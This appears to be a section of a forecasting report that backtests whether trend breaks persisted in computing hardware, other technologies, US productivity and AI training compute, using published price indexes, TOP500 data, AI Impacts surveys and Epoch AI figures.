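Aizcorbe and colleagues tested for breaks in three quality-adjusted price indexes that ended in 2004. They applied the Bai–Perron method to changes in log prices because preliminary tests could not rule out a random walk. The table gives average yearly price declines and the significance level of each break.

| Index | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 | Breaks found |
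|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% | 63% | about 40% | 1994 (5%), 2001 (5%) |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 28% | 48% | much slower | 1995 (5%), 2001 (10%) |
| All integrated circuits | 22.5% | about 45% | 28% | 1995 (10%) |

Aizcorbe and colleagues allowed for at most two breaks, partly because a chart of the prices suggested no more than two, so their choice relied on hindsight. The memory chip result is also less convincing than its significance level suggests, because a glut followed by a recovery can look like a change in trend. Manufacturers had greatly expanded their capacity, and prices fell fast from late 1995 to mid-1998, then hardly moved until late 2000.

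The acceleration did not last in any of the three indexes. Microprocessor prices later fell by 40% a year, which is closer to the rate before the acceleration than to the rate during it, since the midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale is a fall of 49% a year. Memory chip prices went back to roughly their pre-1995 pace.

Jorgenson's 2001 paper came about seven years after the break, and the formal tests, which used prices up to 2004, came later. A forecaster in 2001 who extended the faster rate of decline in microprocessor prices by three years would have predicted a 2004 price at 5% of the 2001 level. The old rate would have given 34%. The actual price was about 22%, so the faster rate missed by a factor of more than four and the old rate by a factor of 1.6.

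The underlying technology also sped up in the 1990s, and that change lasted much longer. Engineers measure its pace by the technology cycle, the time it takes to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which roughly halves the area of a component. Byrne and colleagues report that Intel's cycle averaged 2.9 years from 1971 to 1994 and 1.9 years from 1994 to 2014. A 2001 forecast that extended the two-year cycle would have been accurate for more than a decade.

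In 2015 Intel's chief executive acknowledged that the cycle between chip generations had lengthened to about two and a half years. On a logarithmic scale, this is closer to the pace before 1994 than to the faster pace that followed, so the acceleration in transistor density had also reversed after two decades.

Chip prices diverged from the technology trend mainly because profit margins changed. Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price per transistor into its cost and the manufacturer's markup. For memory chips, a falling markup explained most of the acceleration in price declines, and the markup's recovery explained much of the later slowdown. For microprocessors, cost and markup together explained only about a quarter of the acceleration. The rest probably came from quality improvements that transistor counts don't measure, such as built-in cache memory. Intel's cost per transistor for its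 leading chips fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no slowdown in 2001.

The date of the technological speed-up is uncertain. The industry's technology roadmap first put it in the mid-1990s, but the 2005 edition moved it to 1998, about three years after prices began falling faster. A backtest that used the earlier edition would have shown the two changes happening together.

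### Official prices that almost stopped falling

The official US producer price index for microprocessors seemed to show a second, much larger slowdown. It fell by an average of 48% a year in 2000–2004, 26% in 2004–2009 and 6% in 2009–2013. Byrne and colleagues traced most of the apparent slowdown to the way the index works.

The index follows the price of each chip model over time. That worked while Intel cut the prices of older chips as better ones came out. Every desktop chip that Intel launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those launched after 2009 did. Suppose an existing chip stays at $100 and Intel launches one that is twice as fast, also for $100. The index does not change, although the price of a given amount of performance has halved.

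Byrne and colleagues instead compared chips across pairs of neighbouring years with a hedonic regression, which separates the effect of quality on price from the effect of time:

$$\ln p_i = a + b \ln s_i + \delta D_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of chip $i$, $s_i$ is its score on the SPEC performance tests, and $D_i$ is 1 if the price comes from the later year and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\delta$ is the change in the log price at constant performance. Their preferred version uses only prices from early in a chip's life, because they suspected that Intel's list prices for older chips no longer matched what buyers paid.

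| Average yearly price decline | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Adjusted for performance, early prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Adjusted for performance, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The index in the bottom row, which adjusts for features such as clock speed instead of measured performance, is the main evidence for a real slowdown. Flamm had obtained broadly similar results. Byrne and colleagues reply that after 2004 these features no longer reflected a chip's speed. The index implies no improvement in chip quality from 2010 to 2013, while scores on the performance tests kept rising.

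Their argument is persuasive, but the preferred index is noisy. By their estimates, quality-adjusted prices fell by 64% in 2011 and by 22% in 2013. The 13 yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.26 in logarithms, so a four-year average has a standard error of about 0.13. The official decline of 6% a year is more than three standard errors from the preferred estimate of 42%, which makes a near-halt in price declines very hard to believe. A slowdown to about 25% a year would be within two standard errors. Transaction prices could settle the matter, but Intel doesn't release them.

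The first version of the paper came out in 2015, about a decade after the official index began to diverge. It reported declines for 2008–2013 of 43% on the preferred index and 8% on the official one. During that decade, anyone who ran a detector on the official figures could have found a trend break that was mostly a measurement artefact.

Even after the correction, the faster price declines of the 1990s did not last. On the preferred index, prices fell by 44% a year from 2000 to 2013, below the 49% midpoint but still faster than before 1994.

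### Slower processors and slower gains in efficiency

Scores on the SPEC performance tests rose by 60% a year from 1990 to 2000, by 41% from 2000 to 2004 and by 29% from 2004 to 2013. The last figure includes much of the benefit of putting several processor cores on one chip. Intel adopted that design because raising clock speeds further would have produced too much heat.

The industry recognised the heat problem quickly, since Byrne and colleagues cite a description of the new design from 2006. They credit Unni Pillai with drawing attention to the slowdown in test scores in a 2013 study, nine years after clock speeds stalled. The slowdown lasted until at least 2013, when their data end.

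Supercomputer processors changed in the same way, but whether the trend breaks depends on the unit of measurement. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) found that performance per core stagnated in the late 2000s, while performance per socket (one whole processor with all its cores) kept growing by a steady 45% a year. A detector with good data should have found a trend break in performance per core but not in performance per socket.

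Heat also limited energy efficiency. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, which kept the power used by each square millimetre of chip roughly constant. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s.

Jonathan Koomey and co-authors reported in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the first computers. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, mentions slower and faster periods before 1975 but no slowdown after 2000. Koomey had not looked at the recent years separately. A later analysis of the same data showed that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000, according to Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*.

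The break was hard to see in the long record because ten slow years at the end of a 65-year series lengthen the average doubling time only from 1.6 to 1.7 years. Anyone who extended the published rate in 2011 would have expected efficiency to rise 180-fold by 2023, compared with 25-fold at the slower rate.

Koomey's *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"* (2015) reported the slowdown in efficiency growth 15 years after it began. It gave the new doubling time as 2.7 years and forecast that this pace would hold until 2020. Data for 2008 to 2016 from the chipmaker AMD, which employed Koomey's co-author, fell almost exactly on the slower trend.

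Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the highest energy efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports a rise from 4.5 to 65.4 billion operations per second per watt between late 2013 and 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years, with little gain on the latest lists. Both rates are slower than a doubling every two years, the midpoint between the old and new rates, so the break persisted.

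These figures describe computers working at full output. Most computers are idle or asleep much of the time, and Koomey found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than peak efficiency from 2008 to 2016. Manufacturers achieved this mainly by reducing standby power, which has little effect on a machine that runs constantly.

### The TOP500 list of supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a standard set of linear equations. Until 2008, the performance of the lowest-ranked system and the average performance of the list both grew by 91% a year. The lowest-ranked system's growth then fell to 55% a year, and growth in the average also slowed in about 2013.

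Strohmaier and colleagues, who run the list, looked for the cause of the slowdown in new systems without accelerator chips. A system's performance is its number of sockets multiplied by the performance per socket. Before 2008, the number of sockets grew by 29% a year and performance per socket by 45%, which together give 87%. Afterwards, performance per socket kept growing at the same rate, but the number of sockets grew by only 7% a year, which gives 55%. Supercomputers were improving more slowly mainly because their number of sockets was growing more slowly.

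Power costs are a likely reason. Feldman (2017) noted in *TOP500 Meanderings* that a centre at the limit of its power supply has to build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. The Next Platform (2019) reported that Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling. The two explanations are compatible, since adding processors takes more electricity when their efficiency improves more slowly.

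The organisers publicly noted the slowdown in 2014, six years after growth at the bottom of the list had changed. The recession that began around the time growth changed may explain part of the delay, because buyers could have been postponing purchases. Growth remained slower long after the recession ended.

TOP500 reported the change in total performance after only about a year. Its *Highlights* (2014) described a "noticeable slowdown" in June of that year, when the total had grown by 23% in 12 months to 274 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

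By November 2026, the total had reached 19.57 exaflops and the last system 2.857 petaflops, according to a Chinese news report, 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算"灵晟"蝉联世界第一*. From June 2014, the total grew by an average of 41% a year and the last system by 28%. The slowdown therefore persisted, but the 23% figure that first attracted attention exaggerated it, much as newly detected breaks looked too large in Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz's simulations.

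A forecaster in June 2014 who accepted the break would still have made a large error, because growth slowed again. The last system had a performance of 0.134 petaflops at the time. Extending the 55% rate to November 2026 gives 31 petaflops, which is 11 times too high. Extending the 91% rate gives 413 petaflops, which is over 140 times too high.

Half-yearly changes in the total are a poor guide to the trend. The total rose by 25% in the six months to June 2026, from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), and then by 4.4% in the next six. A single machine can cause such a jump. China's LineShine, which first topped the list in June, runs at 2.2 exaflops.

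The list also covers a shrinking part of the world's computing. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Before 2012, each list had about 190 new systems on average. Much of the new hardware now goes to AI data centres outside the list, and 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The TOP500 has grown slowly in recent years, but that is weak evidence of how fast computing capacity as a whole is growing.

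### How the answer depends on the metric

The table lists the breaks in date order. Each delay is the time from the break to the first report of it mentioned above, so it includes years when nobody was looking for a break.

| Metric | Break | Old and new yearly rates | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Mid-1970s | Doubling in 1 year, then in 2 | None (forecast) | Persisted |
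| Technology cycle | Mid-1990s | 2.9 years, then 1.9 | About 7 years | Persisted until about 2015 |
| Microprocessor prices | 1994 | −30%, then −63% | 7 years | Reversed in 2001 |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 2000 | Doubling in 1.6 years, then in 2.6 | 15 years | Persisted |
| Microprocessor prices | 2001 | −63%, then about −40% | Up to 5 years | Persisted to 2013 |
| Official microprocessor prices | After 2004 | −48%, then −26% and −6% | About 10 years to correct | Mostly an artefact |
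| Processor test scores | 2004 | +41%, then +29% | 9 years | Persisted to 2013 |
| Last system on the TOP500 | 2008 | +91%, then +55% | 6 years | Persisted and deepened |
| Total TOP500 performance | 2013 | +91%, then +41% | 1 year | Persisted |

In 2010, whether Moore's law had slowed depended on the metric. Transistors were still shrinking on a two-year cycle, and quality-adjusted prices were falling by more than 40% a year, but clock speeds had stalled and energy efficiency was improving much more slowly. A forecaster therefore has to choose the metric that matters for the decision at hand. A break in one metric, such as clock speed, is weak evidence of a break in another, such as the price of computing.

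The trend in storage also depends on the metric. The density of data on hard disks grew faster in the 1990s, but that acceleration reversed too. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, the speed of hard disks has improved much less because it depends on a rotating disk and a moving arm.

A handful of related series from one industry cannot establish a general rule that hardware slowdowns last and accelerations do not. The accelerations in microprocessor prices and disk density reversed, but the faster technology cycle lasted for two decades. The slowdowns are also not independent cases, because heat contributed to those in clock speed and energy efficiency, and probably to those in supercomputers, which use the same kinds of chips. A physical limit of this kind persists when market conditions change, unlike a price war or a glut. That may explain why the slowdowns lasted longer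 than the acceleration in prices.

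## Trend breaks in other technologies and how often they lasted

Only two of the nine hardware breaks in the last table were accelerations, too few to judge how often accelerations last. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected many examples of sudden progress in other technologies but did not systematically track what happened next. The histories of DNA sequencing, solar modules and US productivity are easier to follow on both sides of a break.

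### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends, because AI might do the same. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of past progress. If a metric had been improving by $r$ a year and then went from $x_0$ in year $t_0$ to $x_1$ in year $t_1$, the size of the jump is

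$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

For an exponential trend, $x$ is the logarithm of the metric. In AI Impacts' example, a metric that had been gaining two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers also judged by eye whether each jump was a clear departure from the earlier trend.

| Type of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
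|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years, and a clear departure | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear departure | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the bottom row, because one event can affect several trends. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes different fields comparable, but it ignores noise and can make a small step look enormous if the earlier trend was almost flat. Rouen Cathedral became the tallest standing structure in 1876 by about four metres, which counts as more than a century of progress. The result also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The tonnage of Royal Navy ships had eleven jumps relative to linear or exponential trends, but none relative to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps accelerating.

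AI Impacts (2019) mostly examined trends that somebody already suspected of jumping, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. It collected about 90 suggestions through a Facebook question, a Quora question, a bounty and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. About 50 of the suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished. A large, clear jump occurred in 32% of the trends, but only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. The survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, although the image recognition data covered only three years.

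### What followed the jumps

A jump can turn out to be an outlier, a level shift or the start of a trend break. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about 40 years.

AI Impacts did not publish a count of how many jumps led to faster growth and how many to a return to the old rate. The closest figure is a quick count by trend in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). At a glance, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The other six trends with jumps had no such match, so anywhere from 14 to 82 of the 88 jumps could have coincided with a new rate.

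Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but adds that someone should check this before relying on it. The count doesn't show how long the new rates lasted. AI Impacts gives growth rates before and after a break for five of its trends.

| Metric | Old rate | New rate | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | Data end in 1800 |
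| Light intensity, from 1943 | 0.5% a year | 90% a year on average | Stalled for 17 years, then for 19 |
| Flight airspeed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | The jet record of 1976 still stands |
| Land speed, from the 1960s | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | Stalled from 1970 for 27 years |
| Superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | Stalled from 1988 for 27 years |

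The superconductor figure is an average that hides a reversal. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* fits a single line from 1986 to the last data point, in 2015. The record rose from 35 kelvin to about 125 in the first two years, then barely moved through 2015. A forecaster in 1988 who knew the true average for the next 27 years would still have been wrong about almost every year. Light intensity also rose in bursts, but its gains were so large that the average stayed far above the old rate.

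*Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes 18 plateaus in 11 series, with an average length of 21 years. Progress resumed after about 14 of them. Researchers identified the plateaus by eye and were looking for cases where progress had stopped, so the sample doesn't show how often technologies stall. It does suggest that progress can resume after stalling for decades.

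New kinds of technology may explain the bursts. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that the first version of a technology usually has little practical value and that improvement is very fast afterwards, but he has not checked this rigorously. Grace describes how such improvement can go unnoticed. Aeroplanes were getting faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, so ships held the speed record until 1919. The first non-stop flight then averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone could have predicted the break by tracking aeroplanes, but not from the record for Atlantic crossings alone.

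### The cost of sequencing a genome

DNA sequencing had a similar break. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Around January 2008, the centres switched from the Sanger method to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. These machines had been on the market for a few years by then, but their progress appeared in the institute's cost data only once the centres adopted them.

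| Period | Cost per human genome | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 22% |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 95% in the first year after October 2007, so almost any detector would have correctly raised an alarm within that year. But the new rate lasted only about four years. Extending it from October 2011 to May 2022 gives a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per genome, while extending the pre-2008 rate gives about $85. Both estimates are too low, the second by a factor of six.

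A forecaster who ignored the break would also have done badly, because the old trend, extended from October 2007, gives about $14,000 in 2022, 27 times the actual cost. Over the whole period, the change resembles a very large level shift spread over four years. The best forecast after 2011 would have started from the new, lower cost and assumed roughly the old rate of decline.

### The solar plateau and the catch-up

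Solar module prices stopped falling in the mid-2000s. *Re-considering the economics of photovoltaic power* (Bazilian et al., 2013) reports that prices stayed at about $3.50 to $4.00 a watt from 2004 until the third quarter of 2008, although manufacturers kept cutting their costs. Generous subsidies in Germany and Spain kept demand high, and a shortage of purified silicon limited supply. When the shortage ended, prices fell quickly, to below $1 a watt in 2012.

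Whether this looks like a trend break depends on the starting year. The table compares prices of $4 in 2004, $4 in 2008 and $1 in 2012, not adjusted for inflation, with the long-run trend, in which the logarithm of price falls by 0.10 a year with yearly shocks of 0.15. It assumes the shocks are independent and starts the record in 1980.

| Period tested | Yearly decline (log) | Distance from the old trend |
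|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 0 | 1.2 standard errors |
| 2008–2012 | 0.35 | 3.1 standard errors |
| 2004–2012 | 0.17 | 1.2 standard errors |

An analyst who started in 2008 would have found strong evidence of an acceleration, because the starting price was unusually high. Most of that evidence disappears over the full eight years. AI Impacts' method allows for this problem by not counting it as a jump when a metric stalls and then makes up the lost progress at once.

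The fast decline of 2008–2012 did not last. The 75% fall in the eight years from 2017 averages 0.17 a year, which is closer to the old trend of 0.10 than to 0.35, so the acceleration reversed by the definition of persistence. The case is close, because using the plateau years' rate of zero as the old rate would give a tie. The average for 2004–2012 was also 0.17, which suggests that the underlying trend may have become somewhat faster than 0.10 a year. This is a much smaller change than a detector would have reported in 2012.

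### US productivity in real time

Economists have used archived data to study trend breaks in productivity (output per hour of work), though it is not a technology. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), trend productivity grew by 2.9% a year until 1973, by 1.3% a year for the next 24 years, and by 2.9% a year again from 1997. Economists took many years to recognise the 1973 slowdown. It is widely believed that policymakers assumed the economy could still grow at the old pace, set interest rates too low, and so contributed to the high inflation that followed.

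Noise explains much of the delay. Quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points, more than twice the 1.6-point change in trend. If quarterly shocks are independent, an analyst who looked only at productivity and knew the old rate exactly would have needed about six years for that change to reach two standard errors. If the analyst also had to estimate the old rate from the years since 1973, it would have taken about eight years, until 2005.

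One way to shorten the delay is to add other series that share the trend. In growth theory, faster productivity growth eventually raises wages and consumption at the same rate. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, therefore combined output, pay and consumption per hour, and used hours worked to help identify the business cycle. Each series $i$ follows

$$Q_{it} = \gamma_i X_t + \lambda_i x_t + z_{it}$$

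where $X_t$ is the shared trend, $x_t$ is the business cycle and $z_{it}$ is noise particular to that series. The growth rate of $X_t$ switches between a high and a low value. Each quarter, the model gives a probability that the economy is in the high-growth state.

Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone were not enough to show a switch in the 1990s, even with a control for the business cycle. The evidence from pay and consumption was decisive. In their 2006 study, however, adding stock prices mostly made the estimates more erratic.

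The 2006 study also tested the model on the data vintages available each August from 1993, except 1996. The estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly with the August 1998 vintage. With the August 1999 vintage, the estimates were almost the same as those based on data up to 2006. The model therefore took one to two years to detect the 1997 switch, or two to three years if the faster growth began in 1996. According to Kahn and Rich, it was only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept rising, that most economists accepted that the faster growth would last.

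This is one of the few backtests to use real data vintages, but Kahn and Rich designed the model after the acceleration. They knew that productivity growth had been high, then low, then high again, and a model with two growth rates fits that history well. An economist in 1996 might have chosen a different model.

Hansen (2001) illustrated standard break tests with productivity in durable-goods manufacturing in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*. The paper's first version dates from January 2001, about five years after growth picked up. Kahn and Rich point out that such tests don't estimate how long a new rate will last. Their own model does, using the estimated probability of leaving each state, but it had only two switches since 1947 to estimate those probabilities from, so its answer is little more than a guess.

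The acceleration lasted about eight years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later put productivity growth from 2005 to 2018 at about 1.3% a year, the same as Kahn and Rich's low-growth rate. Few forecasters expected the slowdown. In December 2004, Jorgenson and two co-authors projected growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade, up from 2.2% in their 2002 projection, according to the New York Fed's *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (2004). *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, however, found signs that the acceleration had levelled off.

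Kahn and Rich's model did give a warning from mid-2005, when weak pay growth raised its estimated probability of a low-growth state, though the probability stayed below 35%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised the pay figures upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. In hindsight, the warning came at about the right time, though this may have been luck, since it relied on figures that the bureau later revised. A forecaster who dismissed the warning and extended 2.9% growth for ten years would have overestimated output per hour by about 17%. In a later post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the model forecast growth below 2% for the next five years.

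Gordon (2016), in *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations*, raises the possibility that the unusually fast growth of 2001–04 may also have been partly a measurement illusion. That could weaken the evidence for a faster trend, because strong growth in 2001 persuaded many economists that the trend was real.

### How many breaks lasted

These three histories contain seven breaks. Slowdowns that ended an acceleration count separately, as they did for hardware.

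| Metric | Break | Old and new yearly rates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 1973 | +2.9%, then +1.3% | Persisted until the mid-1990s |
| Productivity | 1997 | +1.3%, then +2.9% | Reversed about 2005 |
| Productivity | About 2005 | +2.9%, then +1.3% | Persisted to 2018 |
| Solar module prices | 2004 | −10%, then about 0% | Reversed in 2008 |
| Solar module prices | 2008 | −10% (long-run trend), then −29% | Reversed after 2012 |
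| Sequencing cost | 2008 | −35%, then −82% | Reversed in 2011 |
| Sequencing cost | 2011 | −82%, then −22% | Persisted to 2022 |

Adding the nine hardware breaks gives 16 in total.

| Type of break | Persisted | Reversed | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerations in hardware | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accelerations elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Slowdowns in hardware | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Slowdowns elsewhere | 3 | 1 | 0 |
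| All | 10 | 5 | 1 |

One of the five accelerations persisted, compared with nine of the eleven slowdowns. If the cases were independent and representative, the 95% confidence intervals for the share that persisted would be about 1% to 72% for accelerations and 48% to 98% for slowdowns. The real uncertainty is larger, because several cases share a cause or come from the same series.

The gap between accelerations and slowdowns is also partly due to slowdowns that only ended a temporary acceleration. Such slowdowns usually persist because they restore the normal rate. The slowdowns in microprocessor prices in 2001, productivity in 2005 and sequencing in 2011 are all of this kind. Without them, six of eight slowdowns persisted, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

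How many accelerations count as lasting depends heavily on how long the new rate has to hold. The faster technology cycle lasted for two decades, the faster growth in productivity for about eight years, and the faster fall in microprocessor prices for seven. Progress in sequencing and solar modules stayed fast for only about four years. Three of the five accelerations therefore lasted long enough for a five-year forecast made at the break. But a forecaster has to detect the break first, and by then part of the faster period has passed.

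Three of the five accelerations in AI Impacts' table also stalled, while the other two, book production and light intensity, kept a faster average rate. Including these five would bring the share that persisted to three in ten, but they fit poorly with the other cases because of how AI Impacts chose its trends.

Famous breaks probably make persistence look more common than it is. A brief acceleration rarely gets a name, because people dismiss it as noise once the old rate returns. Statistical tests also favor breaks that last. In the earlier solar example, a doubled rate had to last 13 years to reach two standard errors, so a break of that size that passes the test on its own data has already lasted a long time. Someone watching a trend in real time also sees the short breaks and false alarms, so the share of apparent breaks that last should be lower than in a collection of historical cases.

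The cases here may also be biased the other way, because the productivity boom and the fall in sequencing costs are well known partly for how they ended. To show which bias is larger, a study would need to run one detector over a large, unselected set of technologies and follow every alarm for the same number of years.

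## How well extrapolation predicted AI benchmarks and training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, provides the most complete backtest of an AI trend. Extrapolating the growth rate that OpenAI published in 2018 would have misled forecasters, and later data show by how much. Benchmarks have a shorter record, in which forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

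### Training compute after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Between 1959 and 2012, it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI did not predict how long the trend would last, but wrote that nobody should be confident it would stop in the short term.

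The table extends both rates from AlphaGo Zero, which used about $1.4\times10^{23}$ operations by OpenAI's figures. It compares the resulting projections with Google's PaLM and xAI's Grok 4, the largest training runs in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| Date | Largest known run | Doubling every 3.4 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | $7.7\times10^{27}$ (3,000 times too high) | $6.6\times10^{23}$ (4 times too low) |
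| July 2025 | $5\times10^{26}$ | $2.3\times10^{31}$ (45,000 times too high) | $2.1\times10^{24}$ (240 times too low) |
| June 2026 | $5\times10^{26}$ | $2.5\times10^{32}$ (500,000 times too high) | $2.9\times10^{24}$ (170 times too low) |

The last two rows have the same actual value because Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so a larger run may exist. But even a run 100 times the size of Grok 4 would leave the forecast 5,000 times too high.

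A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero and assumed training compute would grow at the slow rate of the decades before 2012 would have been much closer in 2022 than one that extended the fast rate. The same approach would have worked for DNA sequencing after 2011. By 2025 the approach was failing badly for compute, because growth had slowed from its peak but not to the old rate.

In 2018, simple arithmetic could have shown that training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for long. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If a run needed $5 million of hardware and chips gave 50% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have had to grow nearly eightfold a year to sustain the trend, and one run would have needed the world's whole hardware budget by 2024. Within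 two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if it continued. More recently, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quoted an analyst who considered a tenfold increase in computing capacity every year unrealistic.

### Whether the trend really broke

The overshoot could mean that OpenAI measured the past badly or that the trend changed. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using a larger dataset of 123 systems. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the period OpenAI studied, so OpenAI's estimate was about right. They found a doubling time of 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap almost completely.

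Yet a single line fitted to both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either period alone. This happens because the later period's line starts at about a twentieth of the level where the earlier line ends. On these figures, the change in compute looks more like a downward level shift than a trend break.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer a different split of the data. They argue that a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, when a few companies began spending far more, and that OpenAI had mixed these with ordinary models. In their data, compute doubled every 9.9 months for the large models and every 5.7 months for the rest. But they first picked out the large models by eye and then set a threshold that selected the same models, so the result depends partly on hindsight. They acknowledge that other readings of the data are reasonable.

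Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses data up to May 2024, looks instead at models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It finds strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. Among all notable models in the same database, adding a break does not reliably improve on a single exponential trend, so whether a detector finds a break depends on which models are included.

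Whether the acceleration of 2012 persisted also depends on whether AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master are included. The acceleration counts as persisting if growth stays above the midpoint between the old and new rates, which is two doublings a year, or fourfold growth. Without the two programs, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, just above the midpoint. Including them lowers growth to 3.3-fold, which would count as a reversal. The latest figure favours persistence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

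Analysts took about three years to report the slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues credit Lyzhov, who pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In 2022, Lohn and Musser still used the 3.4-month rate to project training costs, but they did so to argue that the rate was unsustainable.

### How much one data point mattered

AlphaGo Zero also shows how later revisions to the data can change a backtest. Epoch AI's current list puts its training compute at $6.5\times10^{20}$ operations, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's figure. The new figure may leave out the games that the program played to generate its training data. Those games had accounted for most of its compute.

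On the current list, the largest training run before October 2017 was Google's translation system of 2016. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to that system. Extending this rate from 2016 would have given a forecast for April 2022 that was more than 1,000 times too high. No larger run appeared in the following year. A forecaster who waited until October 2017 and included that flat year would have found a doubling time of 4.4 months and been only 12 times too high. The size of the error depends heavily on a single record and on the date of the forecast. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting models, because outliers tend to dominate them.

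Forecasts from a more ordinary starting point did better. Epoch AI started with GPT-3 in May 2020 and extrapolated growth of four- to fivefold a year. This gave $1\times10^{25}$ to $3\times10^{25}$ operations by GPT-4's release date, and the actual figure was about $2\times10^{25}$. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it gave $4\times10^{25}$ to $8\times10^{25}$, and the actual figure was about $5\times10^{25}$. But Epoch AI had estimated the growth rate from data that included both models, so this was not a real backtest.

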